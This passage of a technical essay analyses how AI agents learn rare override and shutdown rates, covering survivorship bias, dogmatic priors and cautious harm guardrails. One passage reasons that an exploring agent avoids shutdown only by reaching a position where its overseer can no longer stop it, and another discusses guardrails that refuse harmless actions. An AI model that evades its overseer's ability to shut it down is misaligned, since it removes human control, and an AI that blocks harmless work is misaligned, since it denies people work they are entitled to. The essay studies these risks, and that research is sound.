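An agent that starts with a one-in-a-million probability on the true rate needs roughly 100,000 tasks (13.8/0.00014) to reach even odds. The table repeats the calculation for other true rates, each compared with a rival rate one tenth as large.

| True rate | D per task | Tasks to even odds | Tasks to 99 percent | Average overrides by even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
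| 1 in 10 | 0.1445 | 96 | 128 | 9.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0141 | 980 | 1,300 | 9.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0014 | 9,800 | 13,100 | 9.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00014 | 98,500 | 131,000 | 9.9 |

The agent needs about ten overrides in every row. For small rates that differ by a factor of ten, D is about 1.4 times the true rate, so each override provides about the same amount of evidence however long the agent waits for it.

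With so few overrides, the agent's conclusions depend heavily on chance. After 100,000 tasks, the agent in the bottom row has a 54 percent chance of favouring the true rate. After 250,000 tasks, it has a 94 percent chance of giving the true rate a probability of at least 99 percent. If the lower rate is true but the agent initially gives it a probability of one in a million, the agent needs about 206,000 tasks to consider the two rates equally likely, and it would see only about two overrides in that time.

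Even with a better prior, an agent that starts at even odds needs about 33,000 tasks to become 99 percent confident of a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is most of a year at 100 tasks a day. The shortage of evidence affects other methods too. The probability that a log of 1,000 tasks contains no override is 0.90 under the higher rate and 0.99 under the lower. If the two rates are equally likely to begin with, no rule for guessing between them from such a log can be right more than about 54 percent of the time.

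### A log without overrides

An agent rarely has just two candidate rates. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 1. After *n* tasks with *k* overrides, its estimate of the rate (the posterior mean) is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 1/(*n* + 2) if there were no overrides.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, no log of 1,000 tasks can give this agent an accurate estimate. There is a 90 percent chance that the log contains no override, in which case the estimate is 1/1,002, about ten times too high. If an override occurs, the estimate is at least 2/1,002, which is about twenty times too high.

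Safety engineers use the same formula, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes as a common approach in safety applications. The paper calls the prior, whose mean is one half, generally conservative. Overestimating a component's failure probability is usually safer than underestimating it. The agent's full posterior is also less misleading than the posterior mean, because after 1,000 quiet tasks it still gives a 9.5 percent probability to rates below 1 in 10,000.

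The estimate depends heavily on the prior until an override occurs. Suppose the agent gives a tenth of its prior to a rate of exactly zero, as a designer might want, and spreads the rest uniformly. After 1,000 tasks without an override, it gives the zero rate a probability of 99.1 percent and estimates the override rate at about 1 in 112,000. This is eleven times too low, whereas the estimate from the uniform prior was ten times too high. If an override then occurs, it rules out the zero rate, and both priors lead to the same estimate of 2/1,003, which is more than 200 times the first agent's previous estimate.

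*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar jump. If an assessor allows that one type of failure may be impossible, a single failure of that type can be strong evidence that the software is substantially unreliable. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) addresses the dependence on the prior by considering a collection of priors and deriving the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that any of them supports. This protects an assessor from choosing an overly optimistic prior, although someone still has to choose the collection.

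### Accuracy relative to the rate

With a uniform prior, the agent's accuracy depends on how many overrides it can expect to see. The table shows this for a true override rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Tasks | Average number of overrides | Chance of no override | Average estimate, as a multiple of the true rate | Chance that the estimate is within 50 percent of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90 percent | 11 | 0 |
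| 10,000 | 1 | 37 percent | 2.0 | 37 percent |
| 100,000 | 10 | below 0.01 percent | 1.1 | 89 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 0 | 1.01 | over 99.9 percent |

Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, prove that the same pattern holds for a large class of priors and for arbitrarily small rates. They measure *relative error*, the error as a fraction of the true rate. An agent that estimates 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 has an absolute error of 0.0009 but a relative error of 900 percent. Absolute error is the relevant measure if an override delays the agent by a few minutes, but a tenfold error in the rate can reverse a decision if an override would destroy months of work.

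Their assumption about the prior is called Condition P. For a single unknown rate *p*, it has two parts:

- The prior density is continuous and positive at every rate strictly between 0 and 1.
- Near each end the density behaves like a power. As *p* approaches 0, the density divided by *p*^(*a* − 1) tends to a positive, finite limit for some *a* above 0, and a matching condition holds near 1.

The uniform density qualifies with *a* = 1. A density proportional to *p*² qualifies near zero with *a* = 3, even though it is zero at *p* = 0. Every beta distribution, the usual prior for an unknown rate, also qualifies.

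Theorem 1 of the paper then states that for every tolerance *r* there is a number N, which depends on the prior and on *r* but not on the true rate, such that

P(relative error is *r* or more) ≤ *r* whenever *n* × *p* ≥ N.

The product *n* × *p* is the average number of overrides in *n* tasks. The agent's estimate is therefore accurate once this average passes a fixed threshold, however many tasks that takes.

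The proof first compares the agent's estimate with the frequency of overrides in its log. Under Condition P there is a constant γ such that, for every possible log with *k* overrides in *n* tasks, the estimate lies between (*k* + *a*)/(*n* + γ) and (*k* + γ)/(*n* + γ), up to a factor as close to 1 as one likes, though a closer factor may require a larger γ. The prior therefore counts for no more than γ imaginary overrides, which have little effect once there are many real ones. The proof then uses Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how far frequencies stray from probabilities, to show that *k*/*n* is probably close to *p* once *n* × *p* is large.

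For the uniform prior one can take N = 2/*r*³ (2/ε³ in the paper's notation). The average squared error of the estimate is

[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − 2*p*)²] / (*n* + 2)².

By Markov's inequality, the probability of a relative error of *r* or more is at most this quantity divided by (*r* × *p*)². That bound is less than (*np* + 1)/(*n*²*p*²*r*²), which is at most *r* when *np* is at least 2/*r*³.

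For a tolerance of 50 percent, N is 16, which takes 160,000 tasks if overrides occur in 1 of every 10,000. For 10 percent, N is 2,000, or 20 million tasks. This N is larger than necessary because Markov's inequality gives a loose bound. A direct calculation gives about 270 overrides for the same tolerance, which is still 2.7 million tasks.

Fudenberg and colleagues also show that no weaker condition on *n* and *p* is enough. Under any prior that meets Condition P, if the true rate is small enough compared with 1/*n*, the estimate is more than double the true rate whatever the log contains. This happened to the uniform-prior agent with 1,000 tasks. So no number of tasks is enough for every rate, even when the prior is fixed and meets Condition P.

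The threshold N also grows with the prior's bias. If the prior density is proportional to *p*^(*j* − 1), an agent with a large *j* starts out nearly certain that the override rate is high. N must then exceed *j*/3. With *j* = 300, a true rate of 1 in 12 and 1,200 tasks, the agent would see about 100 overrides but still estimate the rate at 0.2 or more, typically about 0.27. The threshold that Condition P gives therefore depends on the prior, and no single threshold works for all priors.

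### A regular prior that learns too slowly

Some priors that are regular over intervals have no such threshold. The paper's example is a density proportional to exp(−1/*p*). It is positive at every rate above zero, so every interval of rates has positive probability. By Freedman's 1963 theorem, the agent still converges to any fixed rate. But the density vanishes faster than any power of *p* as *p* approaches 0. At a rate of 1 in 100 it is proportional to e^−100, and at 1 in 10,000 to e^−10,000.

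For this prior, the estimate after *n* tasks is never below 1/(8√*n*), whatever the log contains. The number of tasks the agent needs therefore grows with the square of 1/*p*. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the agent sees 100 overrides in a million tasks. Its estimate is then about 1 in 950, roughly ten times the true rate. An agent with a uniform prior would be within about 1 percent of the true rate. The agent with the exponential density needs roughly 900 million tasks to get within 10 percent.

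Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, had already given bounds that hold for every log. They showed that the posteriors of all learners whose priors put a uniformly positive probability on every reasonable set of rates concentrate near the observed frequencies at a common pace. Their theorem is strong when rates are moderate. For rare events, Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that it guarantees a small relative error only if the average number of events exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/*p*, so the number of tasks has to grow like 1/*p*². If overrides became ten times rarer, the older result would require a hundred times as many tasks, while the newer one would require ten times as many.

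An agent may only need to know which of two rare events is more common. The paper's example is a physician choosing between a routine operation and a new drug, either of which can in rare cases cause a life-threatening complication. An agent might want to know whether its overseer overrides it more often on database tasks than on interface tasks. Suppose the override rate for database tasks is at least *c* times the rate for interface tasks. Once the average number of overrides on database tasks passes a fixed threshold and interface tasks make up a reasonable share of the log, the ratio of the agent's estimated rates will, with high probability, be close to *c* or higher. This holds even if interface overrides are arbitrarily rare or never happen.

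If the agent has the exponential density for interface tasks, its estimate for them stays too high for so long that it will probably rank the two kinds of task in the wrong order. Both priors are regular over intervals, so regularity does not prevent even this qualitative mistake.

### When a rate floor is worth its error

A designer could try to shorten the wait by giving the agent a rate floor of, say, 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the posterior then concentrates just above the floor. After 100,000 tasks with ten overrides, the estimate is about 1 in 990, and more evidence only moves it closer to 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of so few overrides is about one in 10^30, but the floor rules out any lower rate.

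The overestimate is permanent, so whether it is worth accepting depends on how it changes the agent's decisions. Suppose a backup before each task takes one minute, and an override without a backup loses 5,000 minutes of work. At the true rate of 1 in 10,000, the average loss without backups is half a minute per task, so backups aren't worthwhile. The agent with the floor expects to lose five minutes per task without backups, so it always makes one, wasting a net half minute per task. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, backups would save a net four minutes per task. Always making them is the better policy if there is more than a one in nine chance that the overseer has the higher rate.

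An agent without a floor could eventually learn which intervention rate applies, so the case for a floor is strongest when the agent must act before then or when the overseer may change. Without a floor, a long period with no interventions can leave the agent nearly sure that nobody will intervene, and so unprepared if a stricter overseer then takes over.

Overestimating the rate isn't cautious for every purpose, however. An agent that spends effort on avoiding interruptions would spend too much of it.

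A less extreme prior gives most of the protection without the permanent error. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.99 to an intervention rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks and 0.01 to a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the lower rate is true, the agent will consider the two rates equally likely after about 7,000 tasks on average, and will be 99 percent confident in the lower rate after about 14,000. The agent is too cautious for a limited period, but it can still learn the true rate.

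A designer can also use a floor for planning without building it into the agent's prior. If the designer is confident that the true rate is at least *f*, then *n* = N/*f* tasks are enough for the accuracy that Fudenberg and colleagues guarantee. With a uniform prior, a tolerance of 50 percent and a floor of 1 in 1,000, that is 16,000 tasks. If the true rate is below the floor, the agent will learn more slowly than planned, but it can still learn the true rate.

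A bounded prior cannot replace this knowledge. An agent that initially considers intervention rates of one in a million and one in ten million equally likely still needs about 3.3 million tasks to become 99 percent confident of the higher rate.

### Letting the log decide when to stop testing

Sometimes nobody knows a floor. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider a developer who tests a system repeatedly and wants to know the probability that the next run will show a new kind of failure. This probability is called the *missing mass*, and the statistician I. J. Good studied it in 1953. An agent could likewise ask how likely its overseer is to override it for a new reason on the next task.

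If the possible outputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the missing mass never rises and almost surely tends to zero. As with regular priors, there is no guarantee of how quickly this happens. If there are a million equally likely kinds of failure, a developer who has run 1,000 tests has seen at most 1,000 of them, so the next test has at least a 99.9 percent chance of showing a new one. Li and colleagues point out that, without assumptions, a bound on the missing mass that does not depend on the data would have to be 1.

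They therefore compute the bound from the data. They imagine a gambler who bets that the missing mass is below some value *u*. In the simplest version, the gambler starts with one dollar, and each test multiplies this wealth by 1 + *u* if it shows no new kind of failure and by *u* if it does. If the missing mass were *u* or more, the gambler could not expect to gain, so by Ville's inequality the wealth would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. For *u* = 0.001, it reaches 20 dollars after about 3,000 tests without a new kind of failure. The full algorithm averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so that early failures don't permanently ruin the gambler.

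The error guarantee still holds if the developer checks the bound after every test and stops when it is low enough. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than simple bounds built on the classical Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that test tasks come independently from a fixed distribution that either matches the one in deployment or differs from it in a known way. The guarantee would not cover an overseer who changes habits after deployment.

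### Keeping the truth in play

An agent that cannot wait for 100,000 tasks may still be able to act safely if it doesn't discard the true theory too early. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to derive a bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider a learner that has a countable list of theories and gives the true one a positive prior probability, and they show that for any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the posterior never falls below 0.001.

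The proof follows the number 1/(posterior of the truth). Take the agent that gave equal probability to override rates of 5 and 9 percent, and suppose 5 percent is true. The number starts at 2. An override raises it to 2.8, and a task without one lowers it to 1.958. Weighted by their true probabilities, these average

0.05 × 2.8 + 0.95 × 1.958 = 2.

So the number does not rise on average, and the same holds for any list of theories. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value, which would mean the posterior has shrunk to δ times the prior, is at most δ.

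This bound covers the whole future at once and doesn't require the overseer to intervene at a fixed rate. It is also close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and gives an override on the first task a probability of 1 percent, while its only rival makes that override certain. The two theories agree about everything after that task. If the override occurs, as it does with probability 1 percent, the true theory's posterior drops to 0.0011 and stays there.

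A learner can use the bound to estimate harm cautiously. It ranks its theories by posterior probability and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the shortlist, so the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

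Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete an old backup, and has three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The backup duplicates other files | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| The backup holds a few unique files | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| The backup is the only copy | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The average probability of harm is 0.0048, so an agent that rejects only actions with an estimated risk above 5 percent would go ahead. With α = 0.005, all three theories stay on the shortlist and the cautious estimate is 0.30, so the agent leaves the backup alone. If the true theory had a prior of at least 0.1, this method has about a 95 percent chance of never underestimating the risk. The guarantee holds even if the agent has never experienced a lost backup, which makes the method attractive for rare events.

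The α required also depends on the size of the prior. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, the same guarantee would require an α below 0.00000005, and the shortlist could include theories that the agent considers almost absurd. A designer who knows only that the prior is regular cannot work out which α to choose.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent observations from a single distribution. After some number of observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm never underestimates the true probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations that takes.

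They tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes and ends the game if a reward exceeds a certain level. Ten hidden binary digits determine the average rewards, so the agent starts with a uniform prior over 1,024 possibilities. A 90 percent guarantee therefore needs an α below about 0.0001. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that simply used the average probability of harm. The experiment gives little reason to think that the guardrail can provide the guarantee without giving up much of the reward.

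Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. The theory that the backup is the only copy could be one of these if the agent's log contains no evidence about the backup's contents. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) later applied the shortlist idea to control engineering. Its controller must find which of several locations has a fault, and it chooses where to measure as it goes. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the controller ever removes the true location from its list of candidates. The controller then acts in a way that is safe for every location still on the list, which avoids overcaution when such an action exists. The agent with the backup has one, because it can leave the files where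 they are, but an agent that must choose between two risky actions may not.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability crosses a threshold. But a probability conditional on a very rare scenario becomes undefined when the scenario's probability is effectively zero. The paper therefore proposes letting the guardrail reject questions whose premise is too improbable, especially if harm could result.

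*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further and gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Its guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, whereas the 2024 bound concerns harm under the true theory. The paper treats its accuracy claims as asymptotic and leaves open whether a finite dataset holds enough information for the posterior to assess the hazards correctly. For rare interventions, the posterior can be far from the truth. After 1,000 tasks without an override, a predictor could match its posterior exactly and still put the override rate ten times too high, or eleven times too low if its prior had given a tenth of its probability to a rate of zero.

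## Shutdowns the learner cannot record or never risks

A learner that has seen no override in 1,000 tasks can still correct its beliefs, because any later overrides will appear in its log. It cannot update on a final shutdown, because the shutdown never appears in the log. The convergence theorems assume that observations keep arriving whichever hypothesis is true, and a final shutdown breaks this assumption. A learner can also miss the evidence it needs through its own choices, if it never takes the actions that would produce it.

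### A log that records only survival

Suppose an agent considers two rates of final shutdown, 1 in 100 tasks and 1 in 1,000, and gives each a probability of one half. It learns only from its own history, in which it is still running after every task. Each completed task multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The agent's probability for the higher rate is 0.29 after 100 tasks and 0.01 after 500, whichever rate is true.

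Every prior over constant rates has the same effect. Let p be the unknown rate and E the expected value under the agent's current beliefs, so that its estimate of the rate is E(p). After one more completed task the estimate becomes

E(p × (1 − p)) / E(1 − p) = (E(p) − E(p²)) / (1 − E(p)).

E(p²) is at least E(p)², so the new estimate is at most E(p). The estimate falls with every task unless the agent was already certain of the rate. An agent can still expect more danger at particular times, such as during a review scheduled for task 1,000.

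By Savage's calculation, when the true shutdown rate is 1 in 100 tasks and the rival rate is 1 in 1,000, the log odds of the true rate rise by 0.0141 per task on average. A shutdown, which has a probability of 0.01, raises them by 2.303, and each task without one lowers them by about 0.009. An agent that is still running has seen only tasks without a shutdown, so its log odds of the true rate have fallen with every task.

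### Correct given the evidence, but biased low

The agent has updated correctly. We can imagine 2,000 such agents, half facing each rate, and count them after 100 tasks.

| | Rate of 1 in 100 | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Share facing the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 percent |
| Still running | 366 | 905 | 29 percent |
| Shut down | 634 | 95 | 87 percent |

Each running agent gives the higher rate a probability of 0.29, which is exactly the share of running agents that face it. An outside observer who learned only that a particular agent was no longer running would give the higher rate a probability of 0.87. Weighted by the number of agents in each group, the two probabilities average to the prior of 0.5, as they should, but only if the average includes the agents that have stopped running.

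The 366 survivors that face the higher rate nevertheless all underestimate it. They began with an estimate of about 1 in 180 and now hold one of about 1 in 280, when the true rate is 1 in 100. If we give the other 634 agents the observer's probability of 0.87 for the true rate, the average probability for that rate among all 1,000 rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The evidence as a whole favours the true rate because it includes the shutdowns, which only an outside observer can use.

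Very large errors are rare for a single agent. An agent with a uniform prior estimates the shutdown rate as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* tasks without a shutdown, so it must complete 998 such tasks before its estimate drops to 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100, about one agent in 23,000 lasts that long. If a company started a million agents, about 44 would last that long, and they would have the longest logs and the worst estimates.

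### An agent's growing belief in its own survival

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Martin and colleagues define death as the point at which the environment stops producing observations. When death is possible, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death.

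Every risky environment has a safe twin, in which the agent never dies but the observations have the same relative probabilities. If the risk of death is 1 percent at each step, every observation is 1/0.99 times as probable in the twin. Each step the agent survives therefore multiplies the odds of the true, risky environment against its twin by 0.99. After 500 steps, the odds are less than a hundredth of what they were. Surviving makes the agent more confident that it was never at risk, and only its death could move the odds the other way.

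Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true risk. But an agent that faces a constant 1 percent risk at each step has no chance of surviving forever, so the limit doesn't describe any actual agent of that kind. If an agent has a chance of surviving forever, the true risk must also shrink towards zero in the histories where it survives, so the estimate is eventually right. The step-by-step result matters more in practice because it holds for any agent that is still running.

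The false belief's effect on behaviour depends on the rewards. A dead agent collects nothing, so death counts as a reward of zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all other rewards are positive, and seeks death if they are all negative. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire that makes an agent terminate itself once it is capable enough to be dangerous, though they add that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk. An agent that wrongly believes nothing can kill it would neither try to avoid death nor seek it.

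### The anthropic shadow

Researchers who study natural disasters face a similar problem, since nobody can find traces of a past disaster that would have prevented their own existence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on the historical record therefore understate the risk of the worst disasters. The *anthropic shadow* is their name for the possible past events that are too severe and too recent for anyone to observe.

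In their simplest model, a disaster has probability P of occurring in some past period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. Given that we exist, the probability that the disaster occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 0.091, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their record. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reason for confidence about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

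Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the shadow biases risk estimates the way survivorship biases a sample. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online post that its author calls "extremely uncertain", also rejects the correction.

A formula from Ćirković and colleagues themselves supports the critics. Suppose there are N occasions for a disaster, each with probability α of producing one, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers survive and find *k* disasters in their past is

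(number of ways to choose *k* occasions from N) × α^*k* × (1 − α)^(N − *k*) × (1 − β)^*k*.

Only the last factor involves lethality, and it does not contain α, so it cancels when a survivor compares two values of α. If the survivor's prior treats α and β as independent, the record supports the same conclusions about how often disasters occur as it would if every disaster were harmless.

To see why, suppose some overseers review an agent in 50 percent of months and others in 10 percent, and 90 percent of reviews end with a final shutdown. We start 1,000 agents under each kind of overseer and look at the survivors after a month.

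| Survivor's log | Survivors with a frequent reviewer | Survivors with a rare reviewer | Probability of a frequent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 50 | 10 | 83 percent |
| No review | 500 | 900 | 36 percent |

If reviews were harmless, the first row would contain 500 and 100 agents, and the probability would still be 83 percent. The second row would not change. Shutdowns remove nine tenths of the reviewed agents in both groups, so the ratio between the groups stays the same.

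An agent that takes its survival for granted reaches a different answer. Among survivors, 9.1 percent of those with frequent reviewers have a review in their logs, compared with 1.1 percent of the others. From this, the agent would put the probability of a frequent reviewer at 89 percent after a review and 48 percent after none. These figures are higher because the agent ignores that only 550 of the 1,000 agents with frequent reviewers survived, against 910 of the rest.

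Whether people should treat humanity's existence as evidence of this kind is a hard question. The question is easier for an agent that somebody started at a known time, because the agent had a prior before the danger began and might not have survived. The critics' view seems right for such an agent. The warning from Ćirković and colleagues still applies to a designer who only counts events in surviving logs. In the example, reviews took place in 30 percent of cases, but only 60 of the 1,460 surviving logs, or 4 percent, contain one.

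If every review permanently shut the learner down, the log of a learner still running would never contain one. Its belief about reviews would then depend only on its prior and the time elapsed. If the prior had put the rate of reviews too low, nothing in the learner's own history could correct the error.

### Records of other systems

A learner can correct for this selection effect with evidence that does not depend on its survival. For asteroid impacts, Ćirković and colleagues point to craters on the Moon, where erosion is much weaker than on Earth. They caution that scientists cannot yet date large numbers of these craters precisely, and that most of the big ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an upper limit, unbiased by this selection effect, on how often cosmic catastrophes occur.

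An agent can learn about shutdowns from a record of other agents, kept where a shutdown cannot interrupt it. Shutdowns are ordinary observations in that record, so they again contribute the positive part of Savage's average. An agent might give equal probability to shutdown rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the higher rate is true, the agent would need a pooled log of about 330 tasks, on average, to become 99 percent confident of it, and three or four agents in that log would have been shut down.

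The pooled log helps only if it includes agents that were shut down. Logs collected only from systems that are still running have the same bias as a single survivor's log, however many systems they cover. The other agents must also resemble the learner in whatever prompts a shutdown. Shutdown records from agents that had a stricter overseer or did riskier work may mislead the learner, as the lunar craters can.

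### Interventions the agent resumes from

An agent can also learn from interventions that it survives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers provide a graduated range of interventions, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for procedures that let an agent resume safely if analysis shows that the interruption was unwarranted. Both recommendations serve human control, but they would also give the agent a record of some interventions, if the developer lets it see them.

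The formula from Ćirković and colleagues shows the limits of this repair. If α is the rate of interventions and β is the share that are final, the agent can learn α from the interventions after which it resumes. But each resumption multiplies the likelihood of any given β by 1 − β, which favours low values. Because the agent cannot record a final shutdown, its estimate of β can still only fall. With a uniform prior over β, an agent that has resumed 48 times gives the next intervention a 1 in 50 chance of being final, even if the true share is 1 in 10.

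The rule for resuming can introduce another bias. Suppose 80 of every 100 interruptions are warranted, and the overseer lets the agent resume after all 20 unwarranted interruptions but only 20 of the warranted ones. Half of the 40 interruptions the agent remembers would then be unwarranted, although the true share is one in five. If the overseer let the agent resume only after unwarranted interruptions, all the interruptions it remembers would be unwarranted.

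An agent that can remember an interruption may still not make good use of it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models in web tasks where the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions.

### Actions the agent never takes

The second gap in the evidence can arise without a shutdown. Suppose a coding agent can merge its changes directly or ask for approval first. One hypothesis is that the overseer would reverse any unapproved merge, and the other is that the overseer wouldn't mind. If the agent always asks, its log cannot be used to distinguish the two hypotheses, just as a log of overrides could not be used to distinguish Agent A from Agent B. The agent's beliefs about unapproved merges therefore don't change from its prior.

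Doob's theorem and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem both hold here, so the agent's forecasts of what will follow its requests for approval become accurate. The theorems don't guarantee accurate forecasts of what would have followed an action it did not take. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI likewise learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but in general not the value of the alternatives.

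Martin and colleagues give an example that connects the two problems. One action is always safe, and the other is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never faces any risk, and the odds it assigns to the risky environment against an otherwise identical safe one stay fixed. It becomes certain that it will live forever but still believes that it could die. Similarly, an agent under human oversight could be sure that nobody will shut it down while believing that a particular action would get it shut down.

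Caution preserves a true belief in these cases, but it can also preserve a false one. Suppose an agent can do unsupervised work, worth 0.5 per task, or supervised work, worth 0.6. It assigns probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that supervised work leads to an intervention after which it will never earn anything again. The expected value of supervised work is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, less than 0.5. The agent does only unsupervised work, so its probability for that hypothesis stays at 0.2 forever, even if supervision is harmless.

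This agent's prior meets the standards discussed so far. It is regular over the two hypotheses, is bounded with ε equal to 0.2, and gives the truth a probability of 0.8. More tasks do not help, because the agent would test supervised work only if its probability for the disaster were below one sixth.

### Priors that deter every test

Leike and Hutter show that a prior can protect any habit in this way. They let the policy π be any way of behaving that a program could carry out. They start with any prior that gives every computable environment a positive probability, and call its forecasts ξ. They then construct one more environment, ν, which produces the same observations and rewards as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

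The new prior, which they call *dogmatic*, gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε). It is still regular over the computable environments, since ξ contributes a positive probability to each of them. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical forecasts, so no observation changes their weights. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any departure is worth at most

(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

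which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε.

With ε set at 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that any departure from the policy π leads to hell, so it will keep following π as long as π is worth more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. π could be "always wait for approval" or "never do anything that a person could interrupt". The theorem holds for both, so it gives no reason to expect that an agent's untested beliefs about what leads to hell will favour oversight.

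Leike and Hutter designed the dogmatic prior as a worst case, but an agent can also stop testing without believing that it risks hell. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an agent a choice between a sure reward of 1/2 at each step and an uncertain option. The uncertain option gives no reward before some unknown step and a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the rewards never starting and divides the rest among all possible starting steps. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

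At the first step the agent should try the option, because trying it once and then returning to the sure reward has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries the option at step 100 and gets nothing. Its probability that the option will never give a reward is then at least 102/103, and trying again later has an expected value below 0.46, so it should not try again. If the option starts giving rewards at step 200, the agent will never find out, even though its prior included this possibility.

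### Why trying everything is dangerous

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. Cohen and colleagues show that this has a drawback if the agent must succeed in every computable environment. They consider *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. In any such environment, the value of such an agent's behaviour approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent in a trap meets this standard if it does as well as possible from inside the trap.

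Such an agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, provided that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Suppose it stopped trying some course of action in a situation that keeps recurring. Another computable environment matches the true one so far, but there one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent could not distinguish the two environments from its evidence, so it would miss those rewards and fail to be optimal in the second.

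Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to act in a way that would cause some event with at least a fixed probability. If that probability is 1 percent per attempt, the agent has a 0.7 percent chance of avoiding the event through 500 attempts, and no chance of avoiding it over endless attempts. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction and conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. A slightly weaker version of the result covers agents that approach optimality only on average, including those that use Thompson sampling.

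The theorem also applies to a final shutdown by the overseer. An agent that explores enough to learn everything about shutdowns will eventually provoke one, which ends its learning, unless it reaches a position where no action would give it a lasting chance of doing so. That position could mean that the overseer can no longer stop the agent.

Given this, Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor more often when it expects to gain more information. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and stops asking.

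### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design a deliberately cautious agent that has a mentor. The agent has a countable list of theories about its environment and gives the true one a positive prior probability. At each step it takes the most probable theories, in order, until they hold more than a share β of the posterior, for example 95 percent. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these theories.

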